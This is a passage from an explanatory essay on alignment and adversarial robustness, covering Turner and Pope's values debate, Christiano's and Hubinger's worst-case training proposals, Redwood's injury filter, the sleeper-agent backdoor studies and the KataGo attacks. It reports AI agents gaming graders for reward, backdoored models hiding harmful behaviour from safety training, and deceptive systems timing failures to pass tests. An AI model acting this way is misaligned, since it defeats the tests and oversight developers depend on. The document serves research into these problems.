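Turner also sketched what he called a preliminary program for such a system. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and accepts the first one that its diamond value rates as an improvement. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. This search is narrower than comparing all possible plans, but many small steps, each judged by the same fallible rating, can still raise a plan's rating a lot. The standard attack on image classifiers also works in small steps. Two restraints that an image attack lacks might protect Turner's system. Its suggestions come from a model of sensible plans, and it can predict where a line of thought will lead.

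### A method that works 99% of the time

In March 2023 Quintin Pope, who had developed this theory of values with Turner, published a reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky recommends that alignment researchers think like security experts, who assume that somebody will find any flaw they leave. Pope answered that training has no clever opponent. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. But if an alignment method gives a system good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to make it fail more often. Pope also expected that developers could get from 99% to nearly 100%, for example by training several systems and having them check one another.

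This is an important difference from the defences that Carlini and others broke, but it doesn't make a 1% failure rate acceptable. If a hundred developers each used the method once and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one badly aligned system would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developers would also need a way to recognise a badly aligned system.

Pope accepted that a badly misaligned system would be an adversary, but he denied that this makes instilling good values an adversarial problem now. In the comments, Matthew Gray argued that alignment researchers should always ask how a proposal could break. Pope replied that the real task is to build AI that doesn't exploit its specification, and that the laws governing how often training produces AI that does are not adversarial. He thought researchers had made enormous progress on this task, mostly because large pretrained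 models generalise sensibly from limited instructions. Gray answered that training, though neutral, is still a search for any program that does well on the given data and scores, and it can find one that works against its developers.

### Are people robust?

Pope's other main argument was that people aren't robust either. Extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, yet nobody concludes that all human beings are misaligned. He thought a person or an AI system should be judged by whether it steers towards or away from the inputs that would break its values. People try hard to avoid being tortured, for example, and a chatbot doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaks, even though some users search for them.

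Pope offered some early evidence that language models tend to protect themselves from adversarial inputs. He tested GPT-4 with a hospital scenario he had written. In some runs, the model responded that it couldn't control the cameras. In the others, it switched them off about half the time and almost always alerted staff or security. Pope had adjusted the scenario to get usable answers, and what a model writes about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

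Experiments on human vision support his claim that people have weaknesses of this kind. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and others altered photographs to fool a group of image classifiers, then showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on these photographs than on the originals or on photographs with the same alteration applied upside down. The upside-down comparison shows that the cause wasn't simply a loss of picture quality.

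In a 2023 follow-up, people could look for as long as they liked at two altered versions of one photograph. They had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph didn't show one. They chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. The effect was slight, and nobody mistook the picture for a cat.

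So human perception isn't perfectly robust, and people manage anyway. But a small bias in a forced choice between two pictures is much less serious than a harmful act, and these experiments tested perception rather than values. They also reveal a gap in Pope's argument. People can avoid pain and hunger because they know what these do to them, but the people in the 2023 experiment couldn't have avoided an influence they didn't notice. A system can steer away from a dangerous input only if it can recognise the danger in advance.

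### A planner that finds the flaws anyway

Also in 2023, a LessWrong user asked why a powerful system's safety should have to withstand an adversary. The user wrote that if the system is trying to break its own safeguards, its developers have already made a massive mistake, and asked where the adversary would come from otherwise.

One reader answered that the adversarial inputs come from the system's own planner. In a system built like the best game-playing programs, one network suggests actions, another predicts their results, and a third, the value function, estimates how good those results are. A search program explores many sequences of actions and picks the one the value function rates highest. If the value function badly overrates some strange outcome, the search will tend to find it, even though no part of the system is hostile.

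The reader applied this to Turner's diamonds. Suppose training produces a system whose value function counts an imitation as a diamond. The system may refuse to think about anything that could deceive it, as Turner expects, but by its own standards an imitation isn't a deception. Because it can make far more imitations than real diamonds, it fills the world with imitations.

A second reader replied that the system would have no reason to consider imitations. Making them takes different steps from making real diamonds, and training had rewarded only the steps that lead to real ones. The system would use its planner to look for ways to get diamonds, not ways to get the highest possible output from its value function. The reader compared this to generating 10,000 pictures with a network that produces realistic faces and keeping the five that a fragile face classifier rates highest. All five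 would probably still be faces.

The first reader accepted this for a search of that size. If the generator produces a flawed picture once in a trillion tries, 10,000 tries have only about one chance in 100 million of including one. As with quantilisation, safety depends on the quality of the options the system starts from, and here it also depends on how many the system samples.

They also agreed about one design that clearly does need robust values. It chooses among all possible futures *h* with probability

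$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

where *U* is the system's rating of a future and *T* sets how strongly it favours high ratings. Suppose that *T* is 1, that futures full of imitations get a rating of 20, and that futures full of real diamonds get 10. Each imitation future is then about 22,000 times as likely as each real one. Even if real ones are a thousand times as common, the system chooses imitations about 96% of the time. The first reader thought that this kind of planning could be practical, while the second didn't expect anyone to build a competent system that way.

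The two readers never agreed about the more common design, in which a value function trains a separate network to choose actions. The second reader argued that this network learns habits that earned good ratings in training and doesn't use the value function to evaluate new situations. The first suspected that the network also learns the value function's errors. For instance, if the value function overrates blue diamonds, the network comes to favour whatever makes diamonds blue. An intelligent system that later finds blue paint may then start painting its diamonds.

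### Whose mistake is it?

Shah had raised a related objection to Turner's essays in 2022. He granted that a child who truly values hard work won't try to trick his mother into rating him highly. But somebody has to instil that value, and that can go slightly wrong too. The child might come to value challenges that take hard work, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Developers of a diamond-making system might reward it for showing a picture of diamonds to its camera, and could end up with a system that makes pictures. If they reward it for thinking that a plan will produce pretty, transparent rocks, they could end up with one that covers the universe in clear quartz. Shah asked why this risk should be smaller than the risk of an imperfect grader. He noted that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the system can't exploit its remaining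 errors.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner had only hidden the conflict. The developer's concept of "diamond" may differ from the system's. If so, the system will seem to the developer to be exploiting a loophole when it has found an excellent way to make diamonds as it defines them.

Turner replied that the two kinds of error differ in how much damage they do. One badly overrated plan among an astronomical number is enough to ruin a system that looks for the plan with the highest grade. A value can be somewhat off and still produce good results, which is why two people can both love their mothers without loving them in exactly the same way. He also denied that a difference in values amounts to a search for errors. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks he will dislike.

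Turner's reply is convincing for mistakes that the system would regret. A system that wants diamonds has good reason to avoid being tricked into making something it doesn't count as a diamond, but no such reason to avoid making the imitations or the quartz, because these aren't mistakes by its own standards. Reflection therefore protects the system's values as they are, including any part its developers got wrong.

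How much damage such a part does depends on how the system plans, which the two sides disagree about. Turner, Pope and the second reader assume a planner that develops a few familiar ideas and uses its values to decide which ones are worth pursuing. A rare flaw can then go unused indefinitely. The first reader expects any very capable system to be a good general-purpose optimiser, which will sooner or later try whatever scores well. Shah's position depends less on either view. He pointed out that considering only two or three plans doesn't make a system safe, because some process selected those plans from all the possible ones, and it matters what that process favoured.

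Turner anticipated a version of this worry. He had an imaginary Nate Soares, the MIRI researcher, object that becoming more intelligent looks a lot like considering more options, so the curse should return as a system improves itself. Turner answered that a system that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that leads it to delude itself. That seems right, but the system would have to foresee the delusion, and it would again be guarding only against what it considers errors.

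### Agents that aim at the score

In 2023 the first reader exempted language models from the argument because they only predicted text and had no planner. That exemption is out of date, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that carry out long tasks. Some of these agents behave like the first of Turner's two boys. Two examples from 2026 are the OpenAI agents that Greenblatt helped investigate and the large model that Anthropic deliberately trained on exploitable tasks.

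Both cases support Turner's warning about systems that aim at a grader's score. They also make his alternative look harder to achieve, because nobody designed these agents around a grader. In Anthropic's experiment, training on tasks with exploitable scores was enough to make the model aim at the score. Turner and Pope can reply that the developers rewarded cheating and got more of it. Pope advised in 2023 not to reward an AI system for bad actions, but he admitted that this isn't easy. OpenAI's reward for mentioning goblins shows that companies still reward things by accident.

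Anthropic's model also seemed aligned when a test had no clear grader. This fits Turner's picture of values as influences that are active only in some situations. It isn't very reassuring, though, because a developer who tests such a system in the wrong situations will see only its good values. Charles Foster made a similar point to Turner in 2022, noting that a value trained in one situation may not become active in another where developers want it.

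These agents attacked external graders, or pursued a score because they had been trained to. None searched for inputs that would fool its own values, so Turner and Pope's central claim, that a system with roughly good values will not exploit the flaws in those values, remains largely untested. Testing it would require a system that has values its developers know to be good but slightly wrong, is free to plan widely, and has an opportunity to exploit the error.

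## Can rare catastrophic failures be trained away?

A system won't guard against a harmful flaw that it doesn't classify as a flaw, so some alignment researchers want to find and remove such flaws during training. Adversarial training already does this for image classifiers, with partial success. In his 2018 essay on worst-case performance, Christiano considered whether adversarial training, verification and transparency techniques could rule out catastrophes.

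### How far a search can get

To use adversarial training against catastrophes, developers would train a second system to look for inputs that make the first one do something terrible. An overseer would judge the first system's actions, and training would penalise the terrible ones. Once the second system stopped finding such inputs, the developers would hope none were left.

Christiano's main worry was that some catastrophic failures would always remain after training. He imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The tenth then takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the twenty-fifth a little over a year. A thousand times as much computing power finds only ten more failures in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Suppose developers use that much computing power, remove the first 35 failures, and release a million copies of the system. If each copy meets new situations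 as fast as the original search tried them, the copies will together reach about the 45th failure in roughly a year.

Christiano made up the rate to illustrate the problem, and the arithmetic holds only if fixing one failure does not help prevent others. If many failures share a cause, correcting a few could remove the rest. Greenblatt and Gleave had a similar disagreement about reward models.

Verification replaces the search with a proof that no input leads to a catastrophe. It needs a definition of catastrophe that a computer can check, which nobody has, but Christiano thought a close link with adversarial training might help. The most direct proof would show that each input is safe, one by one, and would be impossibly long. He suggested giving the adversary extra powers, including attacks that no real input could carry out. A system that withstands all of these is also safe from the real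 attacks, and the proof can be much shorter. Certified defences for images already do something similar when they calculate a region larger than the set of outputs an attacker can cause.

Transparency means inspecting what happens inside the network. Christiano imagined aliens who simulate human evolution to breed mathematicians. In tests, the humans might always solve the problems they receive. But by looking inside their heads, the aliens might learn that the humans do this only because they fear death, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

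Developers could then train the system on the faults they had seen, but after many rounds this may remove the faults that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. Christiano advised developers who had any doubts about their methods to treat a glimpse of a possible catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, thought all of this worth researching but saw no strong argument that it would produce a guarantee. An adversary with enough extra information might find every serious failure, but he didn't see how developers could know that it had. Verification would require extending an expensive human judgement to every possible input. Transparency tools would make a system safer, but nobody could be sure that they revealed every failure in a form people understood. These doubts don't depend on the record of image classifiers, and making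 those classifiers robust wouldn't resolve them.

### Situations nobody can construct

Some failures occur only on inputs that no search during training can find. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge, is the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Suppose a system behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. The system can check for them with a single multiplication, but no adversary can produce them during training. Somebody may publish them years later, while the system is in use, and an input containing them would then trigger the failure.

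The example is Christiano's, and so is the proposed remedy, relaxed adversarial training. Evan Hubinger worked it out in detail in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary no longer has to supply an input. It only has to describe one, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer judges how the system would behave if such an input arrived. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. For a description α, the risk is roughly

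$$P(\text{failure}) \approx P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha)$$

The first factor is the chance that the described situation comes up in use, and the second is the chance that the system then behaves unacceptably. If the primes have a 1% chance of appearing and the system is certain to misbehave when they do, the risk is 1%.

Christiano wanted to restrict which descriptions the adversary could use. "Any input that would make the system want to kill everyone" is unfair because it assumes the failure that the test is meant to reveal. In Hubinger's version, the first factor largely serves the same purpose as this restriction, since a situation that will almost certainly never arise adds almost nothing to the risk.

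The second factor is hard to estimate because the overseer can't run the system on an input that nobody can produce. The overseer would instead have to examine the network and notice, for example, that part of it multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. Relaxed adversarial training therefore relies on transparency tools that work even when the system is trying to mislead the overseer. Hubinger's overseer is a strengthened version of the system in training, so it could share the fault it is looking for. He suggested using an older version that the developers already trust.

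A system can also fail at random, without any trigger. Hubinger considers a system that has behaved acceptably at every one of *m* training steps. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, and conditions in use are exactly like those in training, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps of use is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean steps in training, the chance of a failure is about 1% over ten thousand steps of use, 50% over a million and 99% over a hundred million. A deceptive system could deliberately achieve similar odds. If it wanted to fail once in use and chose the best failure rate that still gave it a good chance of getting through training, it would fail in use with probability *n*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the number of steps in training and *n* the number in use. Clean training is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable if it will act far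 more often in use than in training, unless there is another reason to expect a very low failure rate.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research ran the most direct test of ordinary adversarial training for this purpose, in a project Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used physical injury to a fictional character as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Given three sentences from a story, their system had to write a fourth without introducing such an injury. When they presented the work at NeurIPS 2022, they contrasted high-stakes problems with low-stakes ones, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough.

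They deliberately made the judging easy. People can usually tell whether a sentence describes an injury, so the experiment left out the problem of supervising work that people can't evaluate. It still had no formal definition of injury to rely on, because no program can decide with certainty whether someone in a story gets hurt. Even people needed labelling rules, which filled eight pages and counted injuries to vampires but not to zombies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*

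A language model trained on amateur fiction wrote candidate sentences. A smaller network with 304 million weights served as a filter, estimating the chance that each sentence described an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the program discarded the sentence and generated another. Any sentence describing an injury that got past the filter counted as a catastrophe.

After training the filter on about 166,000 labelled snippets, Ziegler and colleagues attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each.

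- Contractors wrote injurious snippets from scratch and watched the filter's score change as they typed. They could submit a snippet once the score fell below 5%.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful snippets, and people checked whether the new versions still contained an injury.
- Contractors rewrote existing injurious snippets with the help of two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the score, using the filter's gradient. The other offered plausible replacements for any word, sorted by how much they would lower the score.

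The three rounds added nearly 19,000 snippets to the training data, of which people judged about 6,000 injurious. Attacks could depart from an ordinary story by any amount, so this was closer to the bird-or-bicycle contest than to the usual tests on photographs. Contractors could write any fourth sentence, including ones the language model would be unlikely to produce, because in a future system the model being filtered might itself try to get something past the filter.

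The researchers then timed contractors as they looked for new failures. The table gives the average time per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tools | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tools | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work an attacker had to do. In Christiano's illustration, the time to the next failure doubles each time developers remove one, so training on thousands of examples had achieved about as much as removing one failure.

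The retrained filter resisted most of the snippets written against earlier versions, and the snippets that fooled it also fooled those versions. Training had therefore removed some failures without creating many new ones.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version of the filter missed two or three of them. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

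The strict threshold had a much larger effect. The filter rejected any sentence it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, so it discarded over half of the proposed sentences. Readers still liked the filtered sentences about as much as the unfiltered ones. Redwood estimated that about 2.5% of sentences introduced an injury without a filter, and that the filter cut this to 0.003% before any adversarial training. This supports Christiano's point that a system can avoid disaster by also refusing many harmless actions. But this is easier in stories, which can be continued well in many ways, than in Go, where few moves may be good and rejecting half of them could lose the game.

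### Exploding eyes

The contractors' later examples were mostly borderline. In a small sample of examples written against the original filter, the worst was a scene in which a character had lost a hand. Against the final filter, the worst was a scene in which a dead girl sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too. The change could reflect progress, but the contractors' instructions had also encouraged borderline examples by asking for the lowest possible score.

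After the paper came out, Nate Thomas of Redwood used the same tools to look for blatant failures. In about 40 minutes, he came up with a passage in which a tender conversation in a garden is followed by a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continues with a stream of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through. Astral Codex Ten describes several failures of this kind and suggests that the filter misses the few words of extreme violence because the romantic opening and irrelevant ending resemble other genres.

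Redwood presented the results as progress in its May 2022 announcement. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, asked in the comments whether the method had worked at all. He had hoped for techniques that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and he expected the first doubling of that difficulty to be the easiest to achieve. Ziegler replied that the filter was quite robust by the standards of machine learning and that the team had made more progress on attack than on defence. He pointed out that 4,900 tool-assisted examples are few for a network of that size.

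By August he was less positive, calling the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said the two measurements correspond loosely to two strategies a deceptive system could use. Misses on ordinary stories correspond to failing at random, rarely enough to get through training. The time an attacker needs to find a failure corresponds to waiting for clear evidence that training is over.

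In September, Ziegler published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), in which he apologised for the tone of the announcement. The team had wanted a filter that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, and had fallen well short. He suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the attacks, which would leave it no safer against anything else. He also reported that the filter had barely learned from the hardest examples. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although people had judged most of them injurious.

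That last finding makes the experiment hard to use as evidence for pessimism. If the filter couldn't learn its own training examples, its failure is weak evidence about how adversarial training affects a network that can learn them. Ziegler thought the results showed only that researchers shouldn't expect to achieve robustness easily in hard settings "while making lots of mistakes". He would have trained on the most blatant failures and updated the filter far more often, so that contractors couldn't keep using the same few tricks.

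### Failures that take skill

Ziegler's most important criticism of the task was that the filter could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence. A larger network would have made fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. But the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers take skill. A system that breaks into its own data centre and feeds its operators false readings has to know what it is doing. This made Ziegler somewhat optimistic, because a system that understands such an act well enough to carry it out should also be able to learn not to do it.

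He proposed training the language model itself and counting only vividly described injuries as failures. A weak model would then almost never fail, and a model that did fail would have to know how to describe an injury. This resembles Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures, and most of the failures Redwood found are closer to benign.

Quintin Pope tried the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3, a much larger model. It gave the wrong answer when he asked directly but identified the violence when he prompted it to go through the text step by step. Thomas answered that a failure built for one model will often not work on another, and that the real test is how hard it is to find a failure for the new model with the same tools. Pope replied that the example had also worked on GPT-3 when he asked directly. He agreed that somebody should attack the step-by-step version, but one example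 can't settle how it would do under attack.

Other commentators disagreed about what Redwood should have expected. One critic called the result unsurprising after almost a decade of failed defences against adversarial examples. Another objected that experiments in which people search for text that fools a model are a better comparison than experiments that alter pixels in photographs. According to a later review of Redwood's work, the team had taken on an unusually hard version of the problem by allowing any input at all. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, such as deciding whether the brackets in a string match.

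Astral Codex Ten raised a problem that would remain even if Redwood's filter were perfect. Redwood could test its system on exactly the kind of text it would meet in use. But developers can't learn how a powerful system would behave in charge of nuclear weapons by putting it in charge of them a few thousand times and correcting its mistakes. Asking the system what it would do isn't enough, because it might not answer truthfully. A capable system might also recognise a staged test. These problems are another reason to want an adversary that can describe a situation without having to create it.

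### Teaching a model to hide

In 2024 Hubinger and others tested safety training on misbehaviour they had planted themselves. They trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to pursue a harmful aim. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behaviour could survive the standard methods, including RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively and seemed safe when tested.

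An adversary may find inputs that resemble the trigger and set off the bad behaviour, but never find the trigger itself. Training on those inputs could remove the behaviour altogether, or it could teach the model to tell the real trigger from the imitations. Training rewards both outcomes equally, and the second may take a smaller change to the network. Ziegler suspected a similar problem with his filter, which may have learned to recognise attacks without learning to recognise injuries.

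The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces models with hidden triggers. It does show that a model can still have failures when tests after adversarial training find none. Incomplete adversarial training leaves errors in image classifiers that a stronger attack will reveal, but in a model with a hidden trigger it can also make the remaining failure harder to find. RLHF had a similar but milder effect on the Anthropic models that had learned to cheat on their tasks.

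### Attacking the middle of the network

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the need for the right input by attacking the network's internal signals. It leaves the input *x* alone and changes what the first part of the network, *g*, passes on to the rest, *h*. The attack looks for a small change δ that raises

$$\mathrm{loss}\big(h(g(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where *y* is the desired output. Training then adjusts the weights to counter the change, as usual. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that the middle layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so changing them may activate a hidden failure without an example of what triggers it.

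The RSA-2048 example shows why latent adversarial training might help. The system's misbehaviour depends on some internal signal that the two primes have arrived, and an adversary that can set this signal directly doesn't need to know the primes. The method is thus similar to Hubinger's proposal but more practical, because the adversary changes the network's signals instead of writing a description.

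*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested latent adversarial training on image classification, language understanding and text generation. The method improved resistance to new kinds of attack and to trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, although the training included no examples of either. But the paper reports cases in which methods meant to make a model more robust made it less robust to new kinds of failure.

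Later that year, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) described a version that aims the internal changes at a particular kind of harmful output. It addresses the concern that ordinary fine-tuning may change behaviour only superficially and leave the underlying abilities intact. Adding the targeted version to existing methods removed unwanted behaviour more thoroughly, with little or no loss of performance in typical use.

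These are the most encouraging results so far for training away a failure whose trigger nobody knows, but they fall well short of what Christiano wanted. For the targeted version, developers must know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, even if they don't know what triggers it. They also have to choose how large the internal changes may be. Small changes may never reach the dangerous signal, while large ones can put the network into states that no real input would cause, so that training corrects failures that would never occur. Christiano faced the same choice when he tried to decide which descriptions an adversary could fairly use.

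It is also hard to tell whether the method has worked on a real system. Researchers who plant a trojan know its trigger, so after training they can use it to test whether the behaviour has gone. Developers worried about a trigger they have never seen can't do this. They have to argue from other evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, and such arguments are open to dispute. In 2026 Google DeepMind concluded in its safety reports for the Gemini 4 models that they were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman replied on Redwood Research's blog that the reports don't demonstrate a low risk of losing control of the models.

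## Do more capable systems become robust on their own?

Most of the networks that attackers have fooled were also weak in ordinary ways. Image classifiers of the 2010s made odd mistakes even when nobody was attacking them, and Redwood's injury filter could fail by misunderstanding a sentence. Adversarial examples may therefore result from immature technology and become rarer as systems improve. If so, a decade of broken defences is weak evidence about the far more capable systems that worry alignment researchers.

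People who hope that more capable systems will become robust on their own often conflate three claims: that robust accuracy rises as systems grow, that it catches up with clean accuracy, and that attacking a system gets more expensive relative to defending it. Suppose a larger classifier raises clean accuracy from 80% to 99% and robust accuracy from 40% to 55%. It is more robust, but the gap between clean and robust accuracy has grown from 40 to 44 percentage points. If it also costs 100 times as much to train but only 10 times as much to fool, attacking has become cheaper relative to defending.

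### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so its training had always rewarded beating an opponent. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, like any other player, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can adjust thousands of pixels. KataGo also searches through possible continuations before each move instead of relying on its neural network's initial output.

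The researchers trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to its weights, and it learned only from its own side of the games. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it started to win.

The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker against the patched version.

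The new attacker found a much more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe and, for most of the game, estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. It often detected the danger only one move before losing the whole group, too late to save it. A person who plays Go would see the threat and avoid it.

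Training this attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The table shows how often it beat the unpatched KataGo at different depths of search.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The result at 10 million is rough because it comes from only 50 games, but searching about 2,400 times as many positions clearly didn't remove the flaw.

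The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. It wins only by exploiting KataGo's weakness, which other programs share. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous head start.

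### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training, which used about half as much compute as the original attack, it won 47% of games against a repaired version of KataGo searching 4,096 positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was the same kind of practice on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had continued for another year or more. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like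 KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local rule for judging a group's safety that fails on large groups.

| Repair | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | A new trick, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
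| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new trick, the attacker gets KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it from taking a stone back. The vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the ring flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake.

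The repairs did help. When the repaired KataGo searched 4,096 positions, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the original KataGo with the same amount of search. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little compute. By the end of the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already trained against, but it then lost to new versions of the ring attack that human players find barely different from the earlier ones and no harder to defend against. Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train the KataGo it beat.

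Researchers had seen the same cycle with image classifiers. Here it occurred in a system whose ordinary performance was far above human level, which shows that great skill doesn't guarantee robustness.

It's less clear how far the result applies outside Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The frozen KataGo also couldn't learn from its losses, so the same attack kept beating it, while a human professional would probably have worked it out after a loss or two. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying defences that keep updating as the attacker learns. Large language models are also trained differently, on a huge variety of human writing rather than through self-play.

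In their 2023 essay, Gleave and McLean of FAR AI considered another reply, that KataGo isn't as capable as it looks. It struggles with positions that need careful counting, so perhaps it only imitates intelligence, and a truly intelligent system wouldn't have such weaknesses. That may be right, but it makes the hope that more capable systems will become robust on their own hard to test. If every exploitable flaw is taken as proof that a system wasn't really capable, then capable systems are robust by definition, and nobody can tell in advance which systems those are.

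### A ceiling for small pictures

Go programs provide a few striking cases, but measuring how robustness changes with size takes many networks trained in the same way. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and three colleagues, did this for CIFAR-10. The researchers adversarially trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset, using artificial pictures because the original collection is too small. They fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For training pictures as good as real ones, it is

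$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where *N* is the number of weights in the network and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and the 0.48 never does. The researchers convert the loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × *L*. With an unlimited network and unlimited data, only the 0.48 remains, and robust accuracy stops at about 90%.

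Lower-quality synthetic images raise the loss that can't be removed. The table applies the fitted formula to the best images the researchers had and to perfect ones, starting from the size of their best network. That network had 366 million weights, was trained on 500 million images, and reached 73.71% on the standard test.

| Network and dataset | Training compute | Robust accuracy, best artificial pictures | Robust accuracy, perfect pictures |
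|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 1× | 74% | 78% |
| Each 10 times larger | 100× | 78% | 83% |
| Each 100 times larger | 10,000× | 80% | 86% |
| Each 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000× | 82% | 87% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Robustness on CIFAR-10 does rise with scale, but matching human robustness by scaling would take an impractical amount of compute. The researchers estimate about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. They conclude that progress needs better training methods and network designs.

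The ceiling is less certain than the slow improvement towards it. The formula includes a fixed term by design, and estimating its value means extending the curve far beyond any network yet trained. A second formula that also fits the data has a fixed term of 0.52, which would put the ceiling nearer 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could follow a different curve.

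The ceiling and the researchers' rough estimate of human accuracy on the attacked pictures are both about 90%, but the match may be partly luck. The people in that study were three members of the research team, and the estimate assumes they would have correctly labelled every picture that the network got right. The attack also wasn't designed to fool people, so their accuracy could be lower under one that was.

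The network scores well below people even on a fair test. After the researchers removed the pictures that no longer clearly showed the original object, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The gap was about 17 points both before and after they did this.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy has narrowed faster, from about 41 points for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 20 points for the 2024 one, which has 93.68% clean accuracy. Larger networks, better methods and more artificial training data all contributed. All of these networks were trained against attacks, so their results are not evidence that an ordinary classifier becomes robust just by becoming more accurate.

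### When attackers also spend more

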